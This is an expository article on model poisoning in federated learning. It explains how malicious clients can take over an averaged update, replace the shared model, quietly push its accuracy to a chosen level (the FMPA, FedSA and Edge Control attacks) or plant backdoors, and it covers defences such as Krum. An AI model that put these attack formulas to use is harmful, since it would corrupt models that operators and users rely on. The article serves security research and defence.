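# Model Poisoning in Federated Learning: What Attackers and Defenders Each Want from Convergence

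## How does federated learning work, and how can a participant interfere?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party (a client) trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines these changes into a new model and sends it to the clients, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because phones hold text and photos that are useful for training but often private. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) cited Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" as products that used the method. They also described a smaller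 kind of federation, in which the clients are a few organisations such as hospitals or reinsurers.

Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check that a client trained on real data, or trained at all. A malicious client can send a change that no honest training would produce, and the server will mix it into everyone's model. Most of the theory about this danger concerns convergence, which roughly means that training settles down. Whether a convergence guarantee protects anyone depends on what settles and on whether the attacker wanted to prevent convergence.

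### One round of training

A model is a list of $d$ numbers, its parameters, written here as a vector $w$. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions are. If client $i$ holds $m_i$ of the $m$ training examples and $L_i(w)$ is the average loss on them, then the $n$ clients together are trying to make

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i L_i(w), \qquad p_i = \frac{m_i}{m}$$

as small as possible. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of the loss's $d$ slopes at $w$. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step the other way lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many such steps, estimating the gradient each time from a small random batch of examples.

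Avent and colleagues divide a round of federated training into five stages. First, the server selects some clients; a phone is typically available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current parameters, and each computes an update from its own data. The server then collects the updates, and may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported. Finally, it uses the collected updates to change the model. They estimate that training a model on phones takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, each involving 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of one million to ten billion.

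The simplest scheme is distributed SGD, which suits machines in a data centre. In round $t$ every client computes one gradient estimate $g_i$ at the current parameters $w_t$, and the server steps against the weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, g_i .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The gradients of the $L_i$, weighted by $p_i$, add up to the gradient of $L$, so the server is doing ordinary SGD on the shared loss with the work spread across the participants.

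On phones this wastes the scarce resource. McMahan and colleagues reckoned on upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less, next to which computation on the phone was nearly free, so they had each client do more work between messages. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, begins a round by drawing a random set $S_t$ of clients. Each client in the set copies $w_t$ and takes $K$ steps of SGD by itself,

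$$w^i \leftarrow w^i - \eta\, g_i(w^i) \quad (K \text{ times, starting from } w^i = w_t),$$

and then sends the total distance travelled, $\Delta_i = w^i - w_t$. The server adds the weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} q_i\, \Delta_i ,$$

where the weights $q_i$ are proportional to the clients' numbers of examples and sum to one. (In the original version clients returned whole models and the server averaged those, which comes to the same thing.) A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it reports. With $K = 1$ and every client taking part, FedAvg turns back into distributed SGD. "Update" will mean whatever vector the client sends, $g_i$ or $\Delta_i$.

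After its first local step a client is no longer at $w_t$, and the extra steps make it drift towards the parameters that suit its own data. Take a model with one parameter and two equally weighted clients, with losses $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $\tfrac32 (w-4)^2$. The average of the two losses is lowest at $w = 3$, and distributed SGD converges there. If each client instead trains until its own loss is lowest before reporting, one sends back 0, the other 4, and the average is 2. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved that this can happen in milder form whenever $K > 1$. They built a linear regression problem on which FedAvg with a fixed learning rate ends at a distance of at least the order of $\eta(K-1)$ from the best parameters, even with exact gradients. Shrinking the learning rate during training removes the error.

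The average of two good neural networks can be a bad one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. When the networks started from different random parameters, averaging them gave a much worse model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg starts all its clients from the same $w_t$ in every round, which is the favourable case, but the experiment doesn't prove that averaging always works.

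### What it means to converge

Researchers use "converge" for at least three different things, and the differences matter a good deal once someone is trying to interfere.

In the theory of neural networks it usually means that the gradient shrinks towards zero. A parameter setting where the gradient is exactly zero is a critical point. Yang, Fang and Liu (2021), in *Achieving Linear Speedup with Partial Worker Participation in Non-IID Federated Learning*, give a typical guarantee for a version of FedAvg in which the server has a learning rate of its own. After $T$ rounds with all clients taking part and suitable learning rates,

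$$\min_{t \le T}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nKT}} + \frac{1}{T}\right).$$

The left side is the smallest expected squared length of the gradient over all rounds. So the theorem guarantees that the gradient was small at some round, but not that the loss was low there or that this was the final round.

In a stronger sense, convergence means that the loss approaches its minimum value $L^*$. Li and colleagues prove this for FedAvg, with the gap $\mathbb{E}[L(w_T)] - L^*$ falling in proportion to $1/T$ (their $T$ counts local steps). Their proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl whose curvature never drops below some positive amount. The gradient of such a loss is zero only at the minimum, but neural network losses do not have this shape.

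Practitioners mostly track accuracy on test examples that the model has not trained on, and consider training converged when accuracy levels off at a satisfactory level. For example, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) trained models on small pictures of clothing until test accuracy reached 91% or training reached a maximum number of rounds.

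A curve with one parameter is enough to pull these meanings apart. Let

$$L(w) = 3w^4 - 4w^3 - 12w^2 + 32, \qquad L'(w) = 12\,w\,(w+1)(w-2).$$

The slope is zero at three places:

| Critical point | Loss there | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| $w = -1$ | 27 | bottom of a shallow valley |
| $w = 0$ | 32 | top of the hill between the valleys |
| $w = 2$ | 0 | bottom of the deep valley |

Gradient descent that starts at $w = -0.5$ with a small learning rate moves left to $-1$. The gradient goes to zero and the loss stays at 27, even though the minimum on the other side of the hill has a loss of 0. Test accuracy also levels off because the model has stopped changing, but at whatever level that poor model has. If gradient descent instead starts at $w = 0.001$, just right of the hilltop, the slope is about $-0.024$, so a convergence test that requires only a small gradient would pass immediately.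 Yet the loss is about to fall from 32 to 0, and neither it nor the accuracy has settled.

Theorists accept the weak meaning of convergence because finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function is computationally intractable. But this weak meaning does not match practice very closely either. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured gradients during ordinary, non-federated training. For an image classifier on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, the gradient shrank as the theory expects. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, it hardly fell, and for a classifier on the much larger ImageNet dataset it grew, though both models kept improving. A flat loss curve does not prove that training has reached a critical point either. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, presented evidence that a network's parameters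 may still be moving long distances through flat regions when its loss appears to have converged.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

A malicious client can corrupt the shared model through its training data or through the update it sends. In data poisoning, the client alters its training examples, say by labelling pictures of sandals as sneakers, and then follows the protocol. In model poisoning, it manipulates the update directly and sends whatever vector serves its purpose.

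Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning. A model poisoner can match anything data poisoning achieves by training on the poisoned data privately and sending the result, but a data poisoner cannot produce every update that a model poisoner can. In logistic regression with inputs between $-1$ and 1, for example, no dataset gives a gradient with a coordinate larger than 1 in size, even if every label is wrong, whereas a client that writes its own update can put any number there. Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments, where standard attacks with wrong labels did not work in their federated setting, even with about as many mislabelled examples as a client's whole share of the data. Avent and colleagues point out that a defence against arbitrary updates also covers poisoned data, though it may be guarding against a stronger opponent than the defender actually faces.

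A malicious client's influence also depends on how often the server selects it. If the server picks 1,000 phones per round from a population of 100 million and trains for 1,000 rounds, a given phone has about a 1% chance of taking part even once. In a federation of ten hospitals, each hospital probably contributes to every round, so a malicious one can watch the model change and adjust its attack. In both cases, the server sends the current parameters to every client it selects, so a selected attacker can inspect the model.

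Theorists mostly set such details aside and assume the worst. They call a client that may send anything at all Byzantine, a term from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which presents the problem of faulty computers as one about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The traitors "may do anything they wish", and Lamport and colleagues showed that with ordinary, forgeable messages the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Federated learning theory keeps the unrestricted traitor, but the threshold does not carry over directly, because a trusted server combines the clients' updates and the clients need not agree with one another.

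*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea of Byzantine failure to SGD. In its model, $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. These clients can conspire, and they are omniscient, meaning that they know the server's method and every honest update before they choose their own. The conference version of the paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes of Byzantine failure, so a Byzantine client need not be malicious.

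### Why one client is enough to control an average

An aggregation rule is the function by which the server turns the clients' updates $V_1, \dots, V_n$ into one vector. Distributed SGD and FedAvg both use a linear rule,

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i ,$$

with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. Blanchard and colleagues proved that under any such rule a single Byzantine client can make the output equal to any vector $U$ it likes.

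The proof takes one line. Let the Byzantine client be number $n$, and let it send

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right).$$

Multiplied by $\lambda_n$ and added to the honest contributions, this cancels them exactly and leaves $U$.

With ten clients and a plain average, every $\lambda_i$ is $1/10$. Suppose the model has one parameter, the nine honest clients all send a gradient of 1, and the attacker wants the average to be $-1$, so that the model moves uphill instead of down. The formula gives $10 \times (-1) - 9 = -19$. The server computes $(9 - 19)/10 = -1$ and takes a full step in the wrong direction. In a model with $d$ parameters, the attacker repeats this calculation for each coordinate. More honest clients do not help much, because with a thousand clients the attacker has to send $-1{,}999$, which takes no extra effort.

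The attacker can make the output exactly $U$ if it knows what the honest clients will send, and a small error in its guess shifts the output only slightly. For example, if it guesses that they will each send 1 and they send 0.9, the average is $-1.09$ instead of $-1$. In general, the output misses $U$ by the error in the attacker's guess of the honest clients' weighted sum.

The attack's obvious weakness is that $-19$ stands out among nine 1s. A server that took the median of the ten numbers would get 1 and ignore the attacker, and robust aggregation rules build on that kind of observation. A linear rule has no such protection. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would have to know which client is the attacker. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the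 server never sees the $-19$.

The lemma is often read as a statement about wrecking training, and Blanchard and colleagues themselves draw the conclusion that one client can prevent convergence. It gives the attacker more than that. Suppose the attacker has some complete set of parameters $w'$ in mind. Under distributed SGD it aims for $U = (w_t - w')/\eta$, and the next model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta U = w' .$$

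One client has replaced the shared model with its own model, $w'$, in a single round. The honest clients will start their next round from $w'$ and may move the shared model away from it, unless the attacker repeats the replacement every round. The algebra holds for every $w'$, which could be random numbers or a model with excellent test accuracy that makes mistakes only on a few inputs the attacker chooses.

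## What do attackers want the trained model to do?

An attacker who can replace the shared model with any $w'$ still has to choose which $w'$ to use. Researchers have studied attackers who want to keep training from ever settling, produce a poor model, produce a model with a particular accuracy, or produce a good model that makes a few chosen mistakes. A guarantee that the gradient becomes small rules out only the first of these outcomes.

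### Four outcomes of training

Let the accuracy $A(w)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $w$ labels a random test example correctly, and let $T$ be the last round. The attacker chooses the Byzantine clients' updates to maximise or minimise some quantity, which we call its goal.

To stop training from making progress, the attacker keeps the gradient large in every round:

$$\max\ \min_{t \le T}\ \|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 .$$

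This is essentially the quantity that Yang and colleagues' theorem for FedAvg guarantees will stay small, so the attacker wants the outcome that a convergence guarantee rules out. On the one-parameter curve from the previous section, whose minimum is at $w = 2$, the attacker could make the model alternate between $w = 1$, where the loss is 19, and $w = 3$, where it is 59. In the extreme case, the parameters grow without limit and training diverges.

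An attacker who wants a poor model cares only about the end result:

$$\min\ A(w_T) .$$

*CoSIFL* (2025), a proposal for secure federated learning, defines untargeted poisoning this way. The objective does not require training to be unstable. On the curve, the shallow valley at $w = -1$ suits the attacker well because the honest clients' gradients average to zero there and do not pull the model away. To hold the model at $w = 1$, the attacker would have to outweigh those gradients in every round.

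The attacker may instead have a particular accuracy $a$ in mind:

$$\min\ |A(w_T) - a| .$$

*Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attacker who runs a competing service and wants a rival's model to be somewhat worse than their own. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) later presented other attacks with the same goal.

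Finally, the attacker may want a model that works well except on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_r$, to which it should give the wrong labels $c_1, \dots, c_r$:

$$\max\ \sum_{j=1}^{r} \mathbf{1}[f(x_j; w_T) = c_j] \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(w_T) \ge A_0 - \varepsilon .$$

Here $f(x; w)$ is the label the model gives input $x$, the sum counts the errors the attacker succeeds in causing, $A_0$ is the accuracy that training would reach without an attack, and $\varepsilon$ is the small drop in accuracy the attacker will accept. Bhagoji and colleagues write the sum as their objective and state the accuracy requirement in words. In a backdoor attack, the chosen inputs are all those that carry some trigger. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses, for example, a small square in the corner of a picture.

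A neural network has many parameter settings with nearly the same accuracy, and these can classify a single picture differently. The one-parameter curve can't show this, because only values near $w = 2$ give a low loss. The attacker also benefits when honest clients make the model accurate, since an operator is unlikely to deploy one that performs badly.

### The names for these goals

Papers on federated learning usually call an attack untargeted if it lowers overall accuracy and targeted if it causes errors the attacker chose. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still uses this division. The term "Byzantine" is used less consistently. Blanchard and colleagues used it for what a client can do, but later authors often use it for what the client wants. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia,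 Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) defines Byzantine attacks as attempts to prevent convergence and poisoning attacks as attempts to make training converge to a wrong model. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls any untargeted attack Byzantine.

Bhagoji and colleagues also use goals to distinguish their adversary from the Byzantine attacker of earlier work. They write that the Byzantine attacker wants SGD to converge to "sub-optimal to utterly ineffective models". In their own setting, "the adversary's aim is not to prevent convergence of the global model", nor to bring it to a bad minimum.

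Bhagoji and colleagues took that phrase from *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018), where it describes models in a region of parameter space that honest training rarely reaches. El Mhamdi and colleagues had found in experiments that their attack could push the parameters there. They define the attacker's goal more broadly, as keeping training from "converging to a satisfying state". Ideally, that state is about as accurate as the one training would reach without Byzantine clients. An attacker can therefore succeed either by keeping the model from settling or by making it settle at a poor accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues' summary is fair to El Mhamdi and colleagues, who did want to show that training can converge to a useless model, but it fits less well the earlier work by Blanchard and colleagues, who worried about training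 that does not converge at all.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids the word as a name for a goal. In the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the kind of harm:

- **Availability breakdown** disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. Poisoning does this by making the model worse on all inputs.
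- **Integrity violation** makes the system produce predictions that serve the attacker. NIST separates targeted poisoning, which changes the predictions for a few chosen samples, from backdoor poisoning, which changes them for any input with the trigger.
- **Privacy compromise** leaks information about the training data or the model.

Model poisoning appears under both availability and integrity, because a client that writes its own update can attack either. An attack that sets the model's accuracy to a precise level is harder to classify. Like availability poisoning, it makes the model worse on inputs in general, but users still get a working service, at the quality the attacker chose.

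### What the attacker knows and controls

A goal is only half of a threat model. The other half is what the attacker has to work with, and the papers differ widely on that:

| Threat model | Who is attacked | What the attacker knows | Do attackers collude? | Share of clients | What must stay unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Mhamdi and colleagues | A server running distributed SGD on one dataset | Everything: the server's code, all clients' data, all messages | Yes | From one client to just under half | The update, so that the aggregation rule accepts it |
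| Baruch and colleagues | A server running distributed training on similar data | The data of its own clients | Yes | 20% in the main results | The update; for backdoors, the loss of accuracy too |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | A federated model, clients with similar data | The shared model, its own data and the inputs it wants misclassified | No, there is only one | 1 of 10 or 1 of 100 | The update and any loss of accuracy |
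| Zhang and colleagues | A rival's federated service | The shared model and its own clients' data | Yes | 20% | The update and the cause of the lower accuracy |
| Pan and colleagues | A rival's federated model | The shared model, but not the aggregation rule | Yes | 10% of 50 | The update and the cause of the lower accuracy |

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. Most other attackers in federated learning are gray-box, because they can at least see the shared model. An attacker who registers fake clients may know nothing else. *XFED* (2026) drops the assumption that malicious clients coordinate.

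In El Mhamdi and colleagues' threat model, even the omniscient attacker cannot alter the server's state, impersonate honest clients or delay their messages, so it can influence training only through the updates of the $f$ clients it controls.

Omniscience also helps an attacker less than one might expect when the clients hold similar data. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that their attacker could estimate the honest gradient from its own data. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues describe another substitute. Near convergence, the honest updates change little from one round to the next, so an attacker that took part in the last round can subtract its own contribution from the change in the shared model and use the remainder to forecast the next honest updates. Researchers sometimes disagree about how much information a given attack needs. Baruch and colleagues present their attack as needing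 only the corrupted clients' data, but Zhang and colleagues list it among attacks that require every client's update and gave it that information in their own comparison.

For a proof, it makes sense to give the attacker too much. Suppose a theorem limits the damage $D(s)$ to at most $B$ for every strategy $s$ in a set $S$. An attacker with less knowledge or fewer clients can carry out only some of these strategies, a smaller set $S'$, so

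$$\max_{s \in S'} D(s) \ \le\ \max_{s \in S} D(s) \ \le\ B .$$

The defender can then prove the theorem once, without guessing what attackers will know. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore average over the honest clients' random samples but assume the worst about the Byzantine clients, which they consider appropriate for any safety-critical analysis. However, the theorem limits only the damage that $D$ measures. If $D$ is the size of the gradient, an attacker can still plant a backdoor.

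The same inequality is little help in judging how much danger a real system is in, because the worst-case damage may be enormous even when every strategy within a real attacker's reach is harmless. Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that much of the literature has this problem, and they support the claim with simple probabilities. If a server draws 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. A particular client has a chance of $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000, of taking part in five given rounds in a row, yet some published attacks assume such runs. An omniscient attacker must also wait to see the honest updates, so it can't finish before the slowest honest client does and may miss the server's deadline.

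These figures apply to phones and other large populations. In a federation of ten hospitals, one malicious member is 10% of the clients in every round, the share that Pan and colleagues assume. The smallest phone population that Avent and colleagues describe has one million devices, so an attacker would need to control 100,000 phones to reach the same share.

A defence that has passed tests only against a restricted attacker may still fail against a better-informed one. Vassilev and colleagues note that motivated attackers can get past robust aggregation rules by adding constraints to the optimisation problem they solve to produce their updates. Risk assessors therefore have to state which attacker they assumed, and revise the assessment if that assumption stops being true.

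### Is there anything to gain from ruining a model?

Baruch and colleagues call attacks that merely prevent convergence "not very interesting" because the attacker gets no future benefit from a model that fails. They add that the server will notice the failure and respond, for instance by blocking groups of clients in turn and watching whether training recovers. A backdoor avoids both problems because the operator deploys the model and the attacker can exploit the error at any time.

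The claim that there is no benefit assumes that the attacker wants something from the model, but a saboteur wants to harm the victim. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) defends against an attacker whose whole purpose is to disrupt the system, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues add that participants may lose confidence and leave after a disruption. A rival would gain from that even if the server later found the culprit. Sabotage also takes little work, since Al Mallah and colleagues observe that an attacker who only wants to spoil the model doesn't have to prepare poisoned data or train on it. A defence against failed training would be worth having even if nobody wanted to cause it, because a Byzantine client need not be malicious.

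The same objection can apply to targeted attacks. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues doubt that misclassifying a single input would significantly affect a service, though they expect the technique to extend to more harmful errors. *XFED* treats untargeted attacks as the more severe threat because they can cripple a model entirely. How much an attacker gains from an error depends on the application. An attacker gains nothing when a model labels one sandal as a sneaker, but might gain a good deal if a fraud detector always approves one stolen bank card.

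Baruch and colleagues' claim that the server will notice is better supported. Vassilev and colleagues agree that operators can usually detect availability poisoning by monitoring accuracy and similar measures, because the drop is large. They add that detection during testing or deployment may be undesirably late, since the operator has already trained the model by then. Noticing a failure is also easier than finding its cause. An operator could search for the cause by blocking clients group by group, which is feasible with ten hospitals, but with phones the participants change every round, and secure aggregation would hide each client's update.

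Attackers have openly ruined a system. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as the first real-world case of poisoning. Tay learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down after users had interfered with it for less than 24 hours. The attackers made no evident profit, but they ended the service. In the other cases on the list, the attackers had something to gain from specific errors. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. None of these systems was federated, and none of the known attackers was a commercial rival.

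So the evidence supports what Baruch and colleagues say about detection better than what they say about motive. People do sabotage learning systems for no lasting benefit, but sabotage of federated learning by a competitor remains a hypothesis. A competitor would also have good reason to avoid causing an obvious failure. As Chen, Gong and colleagues point out, an attack that only maximises damage has unpredictable results and tends to cause a sudden drop in accuracy that reveals the attack. In their example, companies train models to bid for advertising space, and the attacker wants its rival's model to be slightly less accurate than its own after a training run that looks normal.

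### Setting the accuracy precisely

Zhang and colleagues' method, the flexible model poisoning attack (FMPA), replaces the shared model, much as in the one-client attack on an average. The difference is that the attacker forecasts the honest result instead of spying on it, and aims for a model that is only moderately bad. In each round it does the following:

1. It predicts the next shared model, $\hat w_{t+1}$, from the models that the server has sent out so far. For this it uses exponential smoothing, a standard forecasting method that averages past values with more weight on recent ones and extends their trend.
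2. Starting from $\hat w_{t+1}$, it trains a worse model $w'$ by rewarding wrong answers and penalising large changes to the parameters. It stops when accuracy on its own validation data has fallen to the target.
3. It computes the update that will turn the server's result into $w'$.

Under a plain average of $n$ clients, of which the attacker controls $f$, the last step takes one line. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average update that the attacker's clients would have sent if they were honest. Each of them sends

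$$\Delta = \bar\Delta + \frac{n}{f}\,(w' - \hat w_{t+1}) .$$

With ten clients, two of them malicious, the factor $n/f$ is 5. If a parameter would otherwise reach 2.0 and the attacker wants 1.8, each malicious client lowers its update by $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, and the average falls by $2 \times 1 / 10 = 0.2$. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor starts with a low one, raises it from round to round and uses its own data to check the effect.

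Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. They aimed for accuracy losses of 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points under nine aggregation rules, eight of them designed to resist attacks. The actual loss was within one point of the target in 22 of the 27 combinations. Under plain averaging, it was always within 0.43 points. The largest miss was 3.29 points, for the 10-point target under a rule called DNC.

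Pan and colleagues object that replacing the model gives the attacker no assurance that training will end at the target, and no control over the speed of the change. Their Federated Learning Sliding Attack (FedSA) borrows a technique from control engineering, sliding mode control, which keeps correcting a system until it follows a prescribed path. The attacker first obtains a reference model $\tilde w$ with roughly the accuracy it wants, for example by stopping ordinary training early. It then measures the gap $e = \tilde w - w$ between this model and the current shared one, and steers its clients' updates so that the gap obeys

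$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k e - C, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad e(t) = \left(e(0) + \frac{C}{k}\right) e^{-kt} - \frac{C}{k} .$$

With $C = 0$, the gap shrinks to zero in proportion to $e^{-kt}$, so the shared model converges to $\tilde w$. A larger $k$ makes it converge faster. If $C$ is not zero, the shared model settles at $\tilde w + C/k$, so the attacker can change its target by changing $C$, without building a new reference model. An extra term in the attacker's formula pushes the model back whenever it strays from the path.

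Pan and colleagues prove that the gap converges in this way, but their theorem is weaker than "performance guaranteed" suggests, because it is about parameters. It determines the final accuracy only to the extent that the attacker knows the accuracy of the model at $\tilde w + C/k$, which it has to find by trial when $C \ne 0$. The theorem also assumes that the aggregated result has a continuous derivative with respect to the malicious clients' models. A coordinate-wise median violates this assumption, because changing one client's value has no effect until that value becomes the median. The attacker's formula divides by the derivative, which is zero until then. In the experiments, Pan and colleagues estimate the derivative from recent changes in the shared model, since the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule.

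The experiments had 50 clients, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 64% to 67% accuracy without an attack, and the attacker aimed to lower that to 60%. Across nine aggregation rules, final accuracy was between 57.2% and 62.2% under FedSA and between 42.4% and 62.6% under FMPA. FedSA missed its target by the most when the aggregation rule was the median. In the worst case, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the target was 80% and the final accuracy was 69.7%. Pan and colleagues suspect that five clients were too few to control a median, though the median's lack of a smooth response may also have contributed.

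FMPA did much worse in these tests than in Zhang and colleagues' own. These tests used half the share of malicious clients and a different network, so it is unclear how much of FedSA's advantage comes from its method rather than from conditions that did not suit FMPA.

Both attacks add small numerical corrections to updates, so they can't be used when clients send rankings instead. In federated rank learning, each client ranks the connections of a fixed random network by importance, and the server combines the rankings by vote and keeps the top half of the connections. In Chen, Gong and colleagues' Edge Control Attack, which works with rankings, the attacker saves an earlier ranking whose accuracy was close to the target, then moves connections up or down in its own rankings so that the vote selects the same connections as the saved ranking. The attacker also widens the gap in votes between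 the connections just inside and just outside the top half, so that honest clients can't easily reverse the result. With 20% malicious clients, the final accuracy missed the target by an average of 0.224% over seven datasets and nine aggregation rules.

The three papers share a co-author, Leo Yu Zhang, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their claims of stealth also need careful reading. Pan and colleagues call an attack undetected when the aggregation rule fails to neutralise it, which they infer from the final accuracy. This does not show whether a person watching the training curve would become suspicious. Zhang and colleagues argue that the server couldn't tell, because it knows neither the clients' data nor the accuracy that an honest run would have reached. That is plausible for a new model, but an operator who has trained an earlier version on similar clients can compare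 the new accuracy with the old, and would probably investigate a loss of ten points, though perhaps not one of 2.5.

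## What does a defender guarantee when it guarantees convergence?

To withstand Byzantine clients, a server needs an aggregation rule that no client can control and a proof that training still converges under that rule. Researchers have proved several different things and called each of them convergence. The early proofs concern the direction of the server's steps. Newer ones bound the distance between the server's step and the step the honest clients would have produced alone.

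### Steps that go downhill on average

Blanchard and colleagues began with direction. Suppose each honest client sends a random estimate $G$ of the gradient that is right on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[G] = g$ with $g = \nabla L(w_t)$. Let $F$ be the aggregation rule's output when $f$ of its $n$ inputs are Byzantine. For an angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 90 degrees, Blanchard and colleagues call the rule $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions:

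1. $\langle \mathbb{E}F, g\rangle \ \ge\ (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 \ >\ 0$.
2. For $r = 2, 3, 4$, the moment $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r$ is at most a linear combination of products of the moments of $G$.

Condition 1 makes the server's step go downhill on average. Condition 2 excludes rules that are right on average but occasionally return an enormous vector, which could move the model far in a single round.

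Convergence follows from adding up the progress made in each round. If the curvature of the loss is at most some constant $C$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w_{t+1})] \ \le\ L(w_t) \;-\; \eta_t (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac{C}{2}\,\eta_t^2\; \mathbb{E}\|F\|^2 ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate in round $t$. The term with the gradient is the progress that condition 1 provides. The term with $\eta_t^2$ is the cost of taking a finite step in a noisy direction, and condition 2 keeps it under control. The server then lowers its learning rate so that the rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, as with $\eta_t = 1/t$. This makes the total cost finite. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the total progress is finite too, which would be impossible if the gradient stayed above some positive size forever. With a few more technical conditions, including one that stops the parameters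 from running off to infinity, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the gradient converges to zero with probability one.

In a model with many parameters, condition 1 restricts a rule's average output only in the direction of $g$. If $g = (1, 0)$, an average output of $(1, 50)$ satisfies the condition as well as $(1, 0)$ does. Condition 2 limits the component perpendicular to $g$, but only through constants that the definition doesn't specify. The gradient can still go to zero when training moves in these perpendicular directions, but the movement can influence which critical point training reaches. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed a rule called Bulyan to limit this movement.

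### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others works against one Byzantine client but fails against two. For example, in a model with one parameter, five honest clients might send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One Byzantine client sends $-100$, and the other sends $-15.8$, which is the average of all seven updates. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks $-15.8$.

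The server could instead search every group of $n - f$ clients for the one whose members lie closest together, but 100 clients contain about 17 trillion groups of 90. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, gets a similar effect cheaply by ignoring distant updates:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, add up the distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. The sum is its score.
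3. Return the update with the lowest score and discard the rest.

The work grows with $n^2 d$, so it stays feasible for large models if the number of clients is moderate. Now let both Byzantine clients send $-10$. With $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, each score adds three distances:

| Update | Squared distances to its three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (two clients) | 0, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 |
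| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| $-10$ (two clients) | 0, 118.81, 121 | 239.81 |

Krum returns 1.0. The plain average is $(5.2 - 20)/7 \approx -2.11$, which would send the model uphill.

Krum can select a Byzantine update, and its proof allows for this. An honest client has $f + 1$ other clients outside its set of nearest neighbours. At most $f$ of them are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and that one is at least as far away as any neighbour. Every distance in an honest client's score is therefore no larger than some distance between two honest updates. Krum selects a Byzantine update only if its score is at least as low, so that update must also lie near honest updates. This argument holds only if the selected update has at least one honest neighbour, which is why Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$. With seven clients, Krum allows at most two attackers.

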